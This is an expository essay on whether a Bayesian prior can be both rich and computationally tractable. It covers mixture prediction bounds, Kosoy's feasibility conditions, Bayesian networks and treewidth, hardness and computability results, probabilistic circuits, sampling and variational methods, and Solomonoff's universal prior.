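# Tractable Bayesian priors, and whether a general agent can have a rich one

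## What does it mean for a prior to be rich, tractable and compatible with the world?

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and, as data arrive, shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data best. The probabilities before any data form the *prior*, those after the data form the *posterior*, and the hypotheses with positive prior probability form the *hypothesis class*. Statisticians use the method as a practical tool, and philosophers of science and theorists of rational agency also use it as an ideal of how anyone ought to learn. The laws of probability determine how the prior is updated to the posterior, but the reasoner has to choose the prior.

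No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, which is a reason to choose a broad prior. But the reasoner also has to calculate how the evidence changes the probabilities, and with a broad prior this calculation tends to be astronomically long or impossible. It is still unsettled whether one prior could be broad enough for a world like ours and still be practical to use. Statistics, complexity theory and the theory of agents all bear on this question.

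### Predicting with a mixture

Suppose that the data are a sequence of symbols x, and that each hypothesis h assigns a probability h(x) to every finite sequence. Write w(h) for the prior weight of h. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior weight of h = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(g) · g(x), summed over all hypotheses g in the class.

Consider a coin that comes up heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, where each hypothesis has prior weight 1/2. The probability of three heads in a row is 1/27 under the first hypothesis and 8/27 under the second, so after seeing them the posterior weights are 1/9 and 8/9. The reasoner can predict the fourth toss without deciding between the hypotheses. Averaging their forecasts by posterior weight gives heads a probability of 17/27, or about 63%. The denominator above, ξ, is also a predictor of this kind, since it is a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses.

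How good is it? A common way to score a forecast is in bits. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that actually came loses log2(1/p) bits, which is nothing for a forecast of certainty, 1 bit for even odds and about 10 bits for odds of one in a thousand. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to log2(1/ξ(x)). Now ξ(x) is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x). Taking logarithms,

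log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/h(x)) + log2(1/w(h)).

The left side is the total loss of the mixture, and the right side is the total loss of h plus a constant. If h has prior weight 2^-20, roughly one in a million, a reasoner using the mixture therefore loses at most 20 bits more than one who trusted h from the start, over the whole sequence, however long it is. In the coin example the weight is 1/2, so the limit is 1 bit; after the three heads, the mixture has lost about 0.83 bits more than the better hypothesis.

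In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) calls the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x) *dominance* and derives most of the theory from it. If the true process is deterministic and has weight 2^-20, a reasoner who always bets on the symbol the mixture favours makes at most 20 mistakes. Each mistake means that the mixture gave the right symbol probability 1/2 or less, which at least halves the probability it gives the whole sequence, and dominance keeps that probability from falling below 2^-20. If the true process is random, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Hutter also proves that if each wrong guess loses at most 1 unit, the square roots of the total expected losses of the mixture and of a predictor that knows the true probabilities differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), where w is the weight of the true process. For w = 2^-20 this is about 5.3,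 so if the informed predictor loses 10,000 units, the mixture loses at most about 11,080, and the ratio tends to 1 as the losses grow. For hypotheses with a continuous parameter, such as a coin of unknown bias, the constant log2(1/w) is replaced by a slowly growing term of about half of log2 n bits per parameter after n observations, which is 10 bits after a million tosses.

Averaging over hypotheses matters to these results. The minimum description length method instead predicts with only the one hypothesis that best combines a short description with a good fit. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* reports that the total loss of this shortcut can be exponentially larger than the mixture's, even for coin tosses.

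The bound also shows the appeal of a rich prior, meaning one whose hypothesis class contains sophisticated models of a world like ours. Suppose a reasoner's class contains only independently tossed coins, of every possible bias, and the reasoner sees the alternating sequence 010101 and so on. The fair coin predicts best, losing one bit per symbol, so the mixture loses at least a million bits on the first million symbols and never learns the pattern. If the class had also contained the hypothesis "zeros and ones alternate", with weight 2^-20, the mixture would have lost at most 20 bits. Including that hypothesis would have reduced the weights of the others by about a millionth, adding less than two millionths of a bit to the mixture's loss even if the new hypothesis had been useless. For accuracy alone, there is little reason ever to leave a hypothesis out.

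The weights must sum to at most 1, so an infinite class cannot share them equally. The usual remedy is to weight each hypothesis by its *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. A hypothesis of 100 bits then gets weight 2^-100, and predicting with the whole mixture adds at most 100 bits of total log loss compared with predicting from that hypothesis alone. No complete description in the language may be the beginning of another, since otherwise the weights could sum to more than 1. This weighting is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, and Solomonoff's universal prior applies it to all computable hypotheses. Hutter reports, however, that statisticians are ordinarily advised to choose a small class that is still large enough to contain the truth. He adds that this advice is informal and falls outside the Bayesian framework.

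### What the calculation costs

Nothing so far has touched on the labour of working out ξ. Three notions from the theory of computation are needed for that.

A function is *computable* if some program produces its value for every input after finitely many steps, however many that is. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Polynomial time is a generous definition of "fast", since it includes algorithms that take n^50 steps, but computer scientists have found it robust, and algorithms that don't run in polynomial time are usually impractical on large inputs.

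The third notion is *NP-hardness*. For many problems, checking a proposed solution is quick but finding one is apparently slow. Given a logical formula in 100 yes-or-no variables, anyone can quickly test whether a particular setting of the variables makes it true, but there are 2^100 possible settings. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although this has not been proved. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so an NP-hard problem may still be easy on the inputs that arise in practice. Much of the hope for a rich and tractable prior depends on this possibility.

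A large class of hypotheses reduces accuracy only slightly, but can require an enormous amount of computation. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and so up to 2^100 hypotheses of that length. If they share the prior equally, the loss in accuracy is 100 bits. But evaluating the sum ξ term by term takes about 10^30 evaluations, so a machine that got through 10^18 hypotheses a second would need about 40,000 years for a single forecast. The whole difficulty arises because the loss in accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, while brute-force computation depends on the number itself.

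In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, named the two sides of the gap. An algorithm is *weakly feasible* if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses or, nearly equivalently, exponential in the description length of the correct one. It is *strongly feasible* if it runs in polynomial time for the full hypothesis class, even when the class contains exponentially many hypotheses. Checking hypotheses one at a time is weakly feasible and works well for a list of a thousand, but it is useless when hypotheses are 100 bits long, where only a strongly feasible algorithm helps. At the time, Kosoy knew of strongly feasible algorithms with proven guarantees only in narrow settings.

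Strong feasibility is possible, though. For example, a hundred coins might each have a heads probability of 1/3 or 2/3, independently of the others. There are 2^100 hypotheses about the full set, but the posterior for each coin depends only on that coin's tosses, so a reasoner can handle the exponentially large class with a hundred small updates. This works because the prior's structure lets the sum over hypotheses factor into one small sum per coin. A strongly feasible prior needs some such structure, but a hundred unconnected coins are a poor model of most things.

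### The question for a predictor

For prediction alone, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) asks for algorithms that are computationally efficient, have strong proven limits on their mistakes, and become almost perfect on rich, natural classes of deterministic sequences. The sequences must be deterministic because a method can appear to do well on random data while recognising hardly any patterns. According to *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026), earlier work meets any two of these requirements, but not all three. Solomonoff's prior is rich and has strong guarantees, but no algorithm can compute it. Deep learning is fast and seems to be rich, but lacks strong proofs. Several other fast methods have good proofs for random processes, but recognise little beyond periodic sequences when the data are deterministic.

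To make the demands precise she replaces the prior by a measure of complexity C(x), which gives every finite sequence a whole number and plays the part of description length. One example is the size of the smallest finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) that outputs the symbol at any position after reading the position's digits. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110 1001 1001 0110, never becomes periodic, yet two states suffice for it: the symbol at position t says whether the number of ones in the binary form of t is even or odd. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, then separates three properties of a predictor:

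- It is *statistically efficient* if its mistakes number at most C(x) + 1 times a polynomial in the logarithm of the sequence's length.
- It is *computationally feasible* if its memory stays polynomial in the length and each step takes time polynomial in the memory.
- It is *computationally efficient* if, besides, the memory stays polynomial in C(x) and in the logarithm of the length, so that a simple sequence stays cheap however long it gets.

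Kosoy proves that a statistically efficient predictor exists if and only if the logarithm of the number of sequences of length n and complexity at most m is at most about m, up to factors logarithmic in m and n. The "if" direction follows easily from the mixture bound, since equal weights on N sequences allow at most log2 N mistakes. But the criterion concerns only mistakes, so a class can meet it and still have no predictor that runs in reasonable time. No comparably simple test is available for the computational properties. In the third paper, Kosoy obtains a much faster predictor by shrinking the class of sequences that count as simple, but leaves open whether this loss of expressiveness is necessary for the speed or only a result of her techniques.

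### The question for an agent

Unlike a predictor, an agent takes actions that affect what it observes next. The *environment* takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every history of actions and observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a possible environment, and a *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior.

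Suppose that one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every press and the other gives nothing. The agent has 100 presses and assigns probability 1/2 to each arrangement. A Bayes-optimal policy presses button A once, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches to B for good. Its total reward, averaged over the two arrangements, is 99.5, which no policy can beat. *Regret* is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy for the true environment. Here it is 0 if A is the rewarding button and 1 if B is, however many presses the agent has. Learning theorists usually ask for regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the regret per step approaches zero.

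Bayes-optimality is defined by average performance over the prior, so it only loosely limits regret, which is measured in a single environment. Regret is never negative, so if it averages R over the prior, it is at most R/w in an environment of weight w. For a weight of 2^-20, this allows regret of about a million times R, whereas a Bayesian predictor's extra log loss would be at most 20 bits. Sharper bounds hold for many classes of environments, but proving them requires using the details of each class. Some environments contain *traps*, low-reward states that the agent cannot leave, and these can make it impossible to bound regret.

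*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) argues for regret bounds rather than good average performance, because we observe only one universe, and a policy that does well on average over a large ensemble of universes might not do well in ours. One reply is that a good prior gives our universe a decent weight, and that evolution, or whoever designs the agent, selects the prior for this reason. That seems right, but it depends on there being a simple and usable prior that suits our world, which is what we are trying to establish.

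The question is whether there is a prior that meets three conditions. Its hypothesis class contains sophisticated models of a world like ours, it favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and an agent can use it to predict and act nearly as well as it permits, in time polynomial in the amount of data and the length of the hypotheses. Strictly, the question should be about a family of priors with ever larger classes, because polynomial time describes growth and means nothing for a single finite case. A prior that puts all its weight on one excellent theory of physics should not count, even though it might fit the world, because only somebody who had already done the learning could write it down.

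In 2018 Kosoy asked for a natural prior with three properties. It should allow a computationally feasible algorithm with a sufficiently good bound on regret; it should rank hypotheses by the complexity of their descriptions, in some appropriate sense; and it should have some universality, like that of Solomonoff's prior but weaker. By 2023 the list had become more definite. What Kosoy now calls a *frugal universal prior* would meet four conditions:

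1. It gives higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an approximately optimal policy is feasible to find, for example in time polynomial in the length of the history and the description length of the hypothesis.
4. If there are no traps, some feasible learning algorithm has a good regret bound.

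Richness replaces universality as the requirement, and it is less ambitious but harder to define. The condition on single hypotheses is new, and it is more demanding than it looks because an agent that knows exactly which environment it is in may still be unable to work out what to do there. Planning methods for a *Markov decision process*, an environment whose next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, typically take time polynomial in the number of states. But a world of 100 objects, each of which can be on or off, has 2^100 states, while its description may fit on a page. The condition seems to require planning in time polynomial in the length of the description, which the ordinary methods do not achieve. Kosoy thinks the learning condition is probably stronger still, since the agent must then find out which hypothesis holds as well as plan for it.

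### Three ways of fitting the world

In the most literal reading of "models that apply to the real world", a prior is compatible with the world if the true process is one of its hypotheses. Learning theorists call such a problem *realizable*, and the guarantees above then apply in full. But no usable prior can include the true process for the whole world, because an agent can only use hypotheses it has the resources to evaluate, and the world contains the agent and much else.

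In a weaker sense, a prior is compatible with the world if its predictions merely come close to the truth. The mixture bound covers this case because its derivation does not assume that h is true. Suppose that some hypothesis of weight 2^-20 loses on average a thousandth of a bit per symbol more than the true process would. Over a million symbols, the mixture loses on average at most 1,000 + 20 bits more than the true process. The 20 bits are the loss from learning, which stops growing. The other 1,000 bits arise because the class does not contain the true process, and this loss keeps growing with more data unless the class contains a better hypothesis.

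In the third sense, some hypothesis describes part of the world correctly and leaves the rest open. For example, a tide table gives the times of high tide but not the price of fish. An ordinary hypothesis must assign a probability to every observation, including fish prices, so bad predictions of those prices may lower the posterior probability of a hypothesis that is exactly right about the tides. An *incomplete model* avoids this problem because it is a set of probability distributions, in this case all those that agree with the table about the tides. Kosoy notes in her 2023 conditions that the object we want may turn out to be a prior over incomplete models.

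## How does the prior decide whether the posterior can be computed?

A reasoner learning the bias of a coin has infinitely many hypotheses, one for every heads probability θ between 0 and 1, and can still update by hand. The usual prior is a *Beta distribution*, whose density at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1−θ)^(b−1) for two positive numbers a and b. Heads has probability θ, so when a toss lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which raises a by 1. Tails multiplies it by 1−θ and raises b by 1. The reasoner therefore stores only two numbers, even after a million tosses. If it starts with a = b = 2, which mildly favors coins that are close to fair, then seven heads and three tails lead to a = 9 and b = 5. The probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a+b), here 9/14 or about 64%.

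Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* to a likelihood (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) if the posterior always belongs to the same family as the prior. Conjugacy depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so changing the likelihood can break it. Suppose an assistant reports the tosses and gets each one wrong with probability 1/10. A reported head now has probability 0.9·θ + 0.1·(1−θ), and multiplying the Beta prior by n such factors gives a weighted sum of n+1 Beta densities. The prior has not changed, but after a thousand tosses the reasoner must keep 1,001 weights instead of two counters.

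That still takes little computation, and so does using an irregularly shaped prior for which no formula exists, because the reasoner can evaluate it on a grid of 1,000 values of θ. But a grid with 1,000 values for each of 30 unknown quantities has 10^90 points.

How hard inference is depends on the question asked about the posterior, as well as on the prior and the likelihood. In some networks of variables, described below, one can quickly estimate the probability of each variable, but finding the most probable setting of all of them together is NP-hard. However, choosing a hypothesis class also fixes the likelihood, because each hypothesis includes the probabilities it gives to the data.

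### Thirty variables, two priors

Suppose each hypothesis is a complete record of whether it rained on each of 30 days. There are 2^30 such records, about 1.07 billion. An unrestricted prior is a table with one entry per record, so to find the probability of rain on day 30, a reasoner has to add up the roughly 537 million entries for records with rain on that day. For 100 days, the table would have 2^100 entries, too many for anyone to write down.

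Now suppose that each day's weather depends only on the day before. Rain follows rain with probability 0.8 and follows a dry day with probability 0.1, and the first day is wet with probability 0.5. Day 2 is then wet with probability 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.45, day 3 with probability 0.8 · 0.45 + 0.1 · 0.55 = 0.415, and 27 more such steps give about 1/3 for day 30. If the reasoner knows the weather on some of the days, a second pass, backward from day 30, accounts for those observations. This prior still gives positive weight to all 2^30 records, so the method is strongly feasible in Kosoy's sense. The reasoner loses expressiveness, however, because the chain cannot represent a rule that day 20 repeats day 3 whatever happens in between.

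*Bayesian networks* generalise the chain. A network has an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete setting, which gives every variable a value, is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

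*Variable elimination* adds up such products without expanding them. To remove a variable, the algorithm multiplies the tables that include it, sums over its values, and replaces those tables with a new one over its remaining neighbours. In the chain, each new table covers a single day. In general, removing a yes-or-no variable with k remaining neighbours takes about 2^(k+1) operations. Those neighbours then count as linked because they share a table.

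The order of removal can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose one disease causes 29 symptoms. If the algorithm removes the symptoms first, every new table covers only the disease. If it removes the disease first, it creates a table over all 29 symptoms, with 537 million entries. *Treewidth* is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, under the best possible order. Neighbours are counted in the network's *moralised graph*, which links all parents of the same child and ignores the direction of the arrows. The chain and the disease example both have treewidth 1. A square grid of 100 variables, each linked to those beside it, has treewidth 10, so a removal takes at most about 2,000 operations even though there are 2^100 hypotheses. If we reverse the arrows in the medical example, so that 29 possible diseases all cause one symptom, the treewidth is 29.

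Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the standard algorithm takes time linear in the size of the network and exponential only in the treewidth. Engineers therefore try to give each variable few parents. Finding the best order in which to remove variables is NP-hard (*Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page of the French research agency CNRS), but a good order is often enough.

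### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

Could some cleverer algorithm do without low treewidth? Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that computing probabilities in arbitrary networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use this formula, in which every bracket joins up to three variables by "or":

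(X or Y or Z) and (X or not-Y or not-Z) and (X or W or Y).

1. Give each of the four variables X, Y, Z and W a node without parents, true with probability 1/2.
2. Give each bracket a node whose parents are the variables in it. Its table contains only zeros and ones and makes the node true exactly when the bracket is true.
3. Join the brackets with "and" nodes, each of which combines the result so far with one more bracket. A single node with every bracket as a parent would need a table that grows exponentially with the number of brackets, while the small nodes keep every table small.
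4. Compute the probability that the last node is true.

Each of the 16 settings of the variables has probability 1/16, and 11 of them make the formula true, so the probability that the formula is true is 11/16. For any formula, this probability is above zero if and only if some setting satisfies the formula. Writing down the network takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for inference in every network would solve satisfiability, which is NP-hard. Multiplying the exact probability by 2^n, where n is the number of variables, also gives the number of satisfying settings, and counting them seems to be harder than finding out whether one exists.

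The prior in this construction is simple, since it treats the hypotheses as independent fair coins. Inference is hard only because of the link between the hypotheses and the last node. Simple prior weights therefore don't guarantee tractable inference if the hypotheses can express arbitrary logical conditions.

Without any data, approximation often avoids the difficulty of exact computation. We can estimate 11/16 by repeatedly tossing the four coins and recording how often the formula is true. About 18,500 rounds give the answer to within 0.01 with 95% probability, even for a formula with hundreds of variables. Such an estimate doesn't settle satisfiability, though, because it can't distinguish 2^-100 from zero. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would settle it, since it must be zero when the true value is zero and positive otherwise. Computing such an estimate is therefore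 NP-hard too.

With data, even a very loose estimate becomes hard to compute (Dagum and Luby, 1993, *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*). The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* puts the limit at an absolute error of 0.5. Always answering "one half" has an error of at most 0.5, so any algorithm that reliably does better would solve an NP-hard problem.

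To see why, suppose an algorithm estimates posterior probabilities with an error always below 0.5. We condition on the last node of the puzzle network being true and use the algorithm to estimate the probability that the first variable is true. Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying setting makes the variable true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying setting makes it false. We fix the variable to that value, add it to the data, and repeat with the next variable. After n estimates, every variable has a value, and together these values satisfy the formula. If the formula is not satisfiable, the same procedure ends with values that don't satisfy it, which a quick check reveals.

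Both proofs rely on tables of zeros and ones. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi report in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that efficient approximation is possible when all the probabilities in a network are bounded away from zero. The paper also shows that a different query, finding the most probable complete explanation of the data, remains NP-hard in such networks, even to approximate.

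A little randomness in each table doesn't make a long record of data easy to handle either. If each of 100 observations has probability 1/2 given the earlier ones, the whole record has probability 2^-100. A reasoner who draws hypotheses and data from the prior and keeps only the draws that match the record would keep about one in 10^30. Better samplers exist, but they need some other way to find the few hypotheses that matter.

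### How necessary is low treewidth?

NP-hardness shows only that the posterior is hard to compute in some networks. Kwisthout and colleagues ask whether high treewidth is the reason, and conclude that it is, with qualifications. They start from *constraint satisfaction*, the problem of giving values to variables so that every listed pair of variables has an allowed combination. Earlier work had shown that the time needed to solve this problem also depends on treewidth. They translate such problems into networks much as Cooper did, but arrange the "and" nodes so that the treewidth grows by at most three. A fast algorithm for networks of high treewidth would therefore give a fast algorithm for constraint problems of high treewidth.

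The result assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables, three per clause, can be satisfied takes at least c^n steps for some constant c above 1. This is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. If it holds, no algorithm for arbitrary networks has a running time of the form (size of the network)^k with k growing more slowly than treewidth divided by its logarithm. Memory may also be a bottleneck. Results in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022), together with a recent conjecture, suggest that deterministic inference algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth.

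These limits apply only to algorithms that must accept any tables. Inference may still be easy for a class of priors whose tables have some special pattern, and Kwisthout and colleagues leave open how much such patterns can help. For example, a thousand jointly Gaussian variables that are all correlated with one another have treewidth 999, yet conditioning on some of them takes only ordinary matrix operations, about a billion steps. This works because a Gaussian prior is conjugate to linear observations with Gaussian noise, so the posterior is also Gaussian.

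Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) use this kind of structure in *2-Step Agent*. They model a doctor who sees a machine-learning system's forecast for a patient and infers what the system's training data must have been like. The doctor's model has to include all the patients in the training data, none of whom the doctor has seen, and standard approximate methods work poorly with so many interchangeable unknowns. They prove that, with linear relations, Gaussian noise and a standard regression model, two auxiliary random quantities can replace the unseen patients exactly, however many there are. The speed depends on these strong assumptions about medicine. Their simulations also show that one mistaken prior belief can lead the doctor to make worse decisions than with no forecast, even though the doctor updates perfectly, so a tractable prior still has to be roughly right.

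### A posterior that no program can compute

All the posteriors so far could be computed with unlimited time. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves that some posteriors cannot be when the data include a real number. This holds even when the joint distribution of hypotheses and data is computable, meaning that a program can draw samples from it to any desired accuracy.

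A simple prior built on a coin toss has a posterior that no program can compute. If the coin lands heads, we draw a number from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, giving each fraction positive probability. If it lands tails, we draw uniformly from the whole interval, which gives an irrational number with probability 1. Given the number, the posterior probability of heads is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 otherwise. But a program can read only finitely many of the number's digits, and any finite string of digits begins both fractions and irrational numbers, so the program can't tell which kind it has.

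This posterior jumps at every point, which might seem unrealistic for a scientific model. The main theorem gives an example whose posterior is continuous except on a set of probability zero. It uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program halts. All programs are numbered from 0, and program n is picked with probability (4/5) · 5^(−n). The chosen program then runs while the binary digits of a number x are generated, one per step. Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that the digit at the step where the program halts is 0 with probability 2/3. Sampling is easy because producing the first k digits only requires running the program for about k steps.

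Suppose somebody observes x and wants to infer which program was chosen. A program that never halts gives x a density of 1. A program that halts at some step gives x a density of 4/3 if its digit at that place is 0, and 2/3 if it is 1. The ratio of program n's posterior weight to that of a program known to run forever, divided by the ratio of their prior weights, is therefore 1 if program n never halts and either 4/3 or 2/3 if it does. Computing the posterior accurately enough would solve the halting problem. Ackerman and colleagues also smooth the construction until the posterior probabilities have derivatives of every order, and the posterior is still uncomputable.

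The posterior becomes computable if the instrument reports x plus an independent error with a bounded, computable density. The likelihood of a reading is then the density of the error needed to produce it, which a program can calculate, so Bayes' rule works as it did for the coin. In the halting example, the error blurs the distant digits, so programs that halt very late become almost indistinguishable from programs that never halt, and the calculation can ignore the difference. As the error shrinks, the posterior approaches the uncomputable noise-free posterior, but no general procedure can determine how small the error must be for a given accuracy.

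Posteriors are also computable when the data are discrete and every possible observation has positive probability. This covers any reasoner with a computable prior who receives data as a string of bits. The theorem is a serious limit on *probabilistic programming*, which aims to build software that performs inference for any model a user can describe. It matters less for the question of rich priors, because measuring everything to finitely many digits avoids the difficulty. The computation may still take far too long. For example, one-way functions make some discrete posteriors infeasible to compute even on typical data.

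### Building a prior out of cheap parts

One can restrict the modeling language so that every model written in it allows fast queries, rather than choosing a model and then looking for an algorithm. *Probabilistic circuits* take this approach. A circuit starts from simple distributions over single variables and combines them with two operations. A *product* node multiplies distributions over separate groups of variables, treating the groups as independent. A *sum* node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables, with nonnegative weights.

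These rules make it easy to sum over unobserved variables. The sum of a weighted average is the weighted average of the sums, and the sum of a product splits into a product of sums because its factors have no variables in common. So to sum out a variable, the reasoner replaces each distribution over it with 1 and evaluates the circuit once from the bottom up. A conditional probability takes two evaluations and a division, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Finding the most probable setting of the variables is still NP-hard unless the circuit obeys a further rule, for instance that at most one input to each sum node is nonzero for any complete setting.

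A network of low treewidth can be rewritten as a small circuit, and so can some networks of high treewidth whose tables contain many zeros or repeated values. A circuit is useful only if it is small, and even for a simple distribution its size can depend on how it groups the variables. Take two strings of 50 random bits, where the second is always a copy of the first. If a circuit separates the two strings at the top, it represents the joint distribution as a sum of terms, each a function of the first string times a function of the second. Arrange the joint probabilities in a table with one row for each value of the first string and one column for each value of the second. The table has 2^50 nonzero entries, all on the diagonal, so its rank is 2^50. Each term contributes a table of rank 1, so the circuit needs at least 2^50 terms. A circuit that pairs each bit with its copy needs only 50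 small pieces.

For some distributions, no grouping gives a small circuit. Given n towns with a possible road between each pair, a *spanning tree* is a set of roads that connects every town without forming a loop. Suppose one spanning tree is chosen at random, with all trees equally likely. The probability that it contains a given road can be computed quickly with a determinant, whose formula adds some terms and subtracts others. A probabilistic circuit cannot subtract, and complexity theorists have proved that any circuit for this distribution must have size exponential in the number of towns. So some priors allow fast queries but cannot be written as a compact probabilistic circuit.

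One newer variant allows negative weights and squares the output to keep probabilities nonnegative. Squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than ordinary ones for some distributions, but must be much larger for some others that ordinary circuits represent compactly. None of these circuit types can represent every distribution compactly. An efficient method for turning every logical formula into a small circuit for its satisfying settings would also let us count those settings efficiently, so presumably no such method exists. A circuit suits a rich prior only if the world's regularities happen to divide up in ways the circuit can use.

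### Sampling and fitting

Much of applied Bayesian statistics relies on approximations instead of conjugate priors or circuits. The approximations work often enough to be useful, and the best known is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The method walks at random among the hypotheses. From the current hypothesis h, it proposes a neighbour g and compares w(g) · g(x) with w(h) · h(x). If g scores at least as high, the walk moves there; otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of g's score to h's. The method doesn't need to compute the difficult sum ξ(x), because it appears in both posterior weights and cancels. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each hypothesis equals that hypothesis's posterior weight, provided that the proposals are symmetric and the walk can get from any hypothesis to any other.

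Sampling can be easier than calculating exact probabilities. In the puzzle network, for example, sampling the last node is easy, but computing its exact probability amounts to counting solutions. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post by Princeton's LIPS research group, points out that some posteriors may also allow efficient sampling but not efficient calculation. Estimates from samples have random error, however. With 10,000 independent draws, an estimate of a probability near one half is usually within 0.01 of the true value, and halving the error takes four times as many draws.

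The larger risk is that the walk may take too long to converge. When the logarithm of the posterior density is concave, the posterior has a single peak, and suitable walks provably need only polynomially many steps. But if a walk reaches a hypothesis that fits well and whose neighbours are all 2^50 times less probable, it will make around 10^15 proposals before it leaves, and until then its output will look just like that of a walk that has converged. Rich classes are likely to contain many such hypotheses. For instance, if the hypotheses are computer programs, changing one instruction in a program that predicts well usually makes it predict badly.

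Some samplers do offer a guarantee. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper) describes a method that examines the network and calculates in advance how long it must run to reach a chosen accuracy with high probability. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) bases its analysis on the combined strength of the dependencies among the variables. Given the hardness results, such bounds must become useless on some networks, but the user can learn this before running the sampler.

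*Variational* methods replace the random walk with optimisation. The reasoner picks a family of convenient distributions q over the hypotheses and looks for the member closest to the posterior. What makes this possible is the identity

log2 ξ(x) = Σ q(h) · log2[w(h) · h(x) / q(h)] + D(q),

where D(q) is the *relative entropy* of q from the posterior, a measure of mismatch in bits that is never negative and is zero only if q is the posterior. The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the sum on the right reduces the mismatch, and the reasoner can do that without knowing ξ(x). If q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, dropping D(q) gives back the dominance inequality. After three heads in the earlier coin example, betting everything on the better hypothesis leaves a mismatch of log2(9/8), or 0.17 bits.

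This is usually faster than sampling and suits large data sets, but more computation cannot make up for a badly chosen family. A popular choice treats all the variables as independent under q. Suppose the posterior gives probability 1/2 to two switches both being on and 1/2 to both being off. Any independent q that leaves either switch uncertain gives some probability to the switches differing, which the posterior rules out, so its mismatch is infinite. The best q therefore gives probability 1 to both switches being on, or to both being off. Its mismatch is only 1 bit, but it makes the reasoner certain of an outcome that has probability 1/2 under the true posterior.

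## Can a prior over all computable hypotheses be computed?

The priors so far covered a fixed list of variables. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express. No program can calculate this universal prior, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable prior can fully replace it.

### Writing programs by tossing coins

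Take a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. Suppose that it is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable program it can imitate every other machine of this kind. Now toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

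Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the chance that the coin tosses produce p. To avoid counting the same tosses twice, the sum leaves out any program that adds bits to the end of a shorter one in the sum. The machine may write more after x, and may run forever.

Suppose a 12-bit program writes zeros forever. A thousand zeros then have prior probability at least 2^-12, whereas a fair coin would produce them with probability 2^-1000. For a string with no pattern, the shortest program may be a command to copy the rest of the program to the output, followed by the string itself. If the command takes 15 bits, every thousand-bit string has prior probability at least 2^-1015.

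The copying command also shows why M is a Bayesian mixture. The tosses begin with this command with probability 2^-15, and the machine then copies out the remaining tosses, so the output is a sequence of fair coin flips. M therefore contains the fair-coin hypothesis with weight 2^-15. Other openings make the machine process the later tosses differently, for example so that a 1 comes up a third of the time. An opening of k bits that describes a machine T contributes 2^(−k) · T(x), where T(x) is the probability that T writes x when it reads random bits. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that these contributions sum to exactly M(x). Short descriptions therefore get high weight, and a hypothesis with many descriptions gets a contribution from each.

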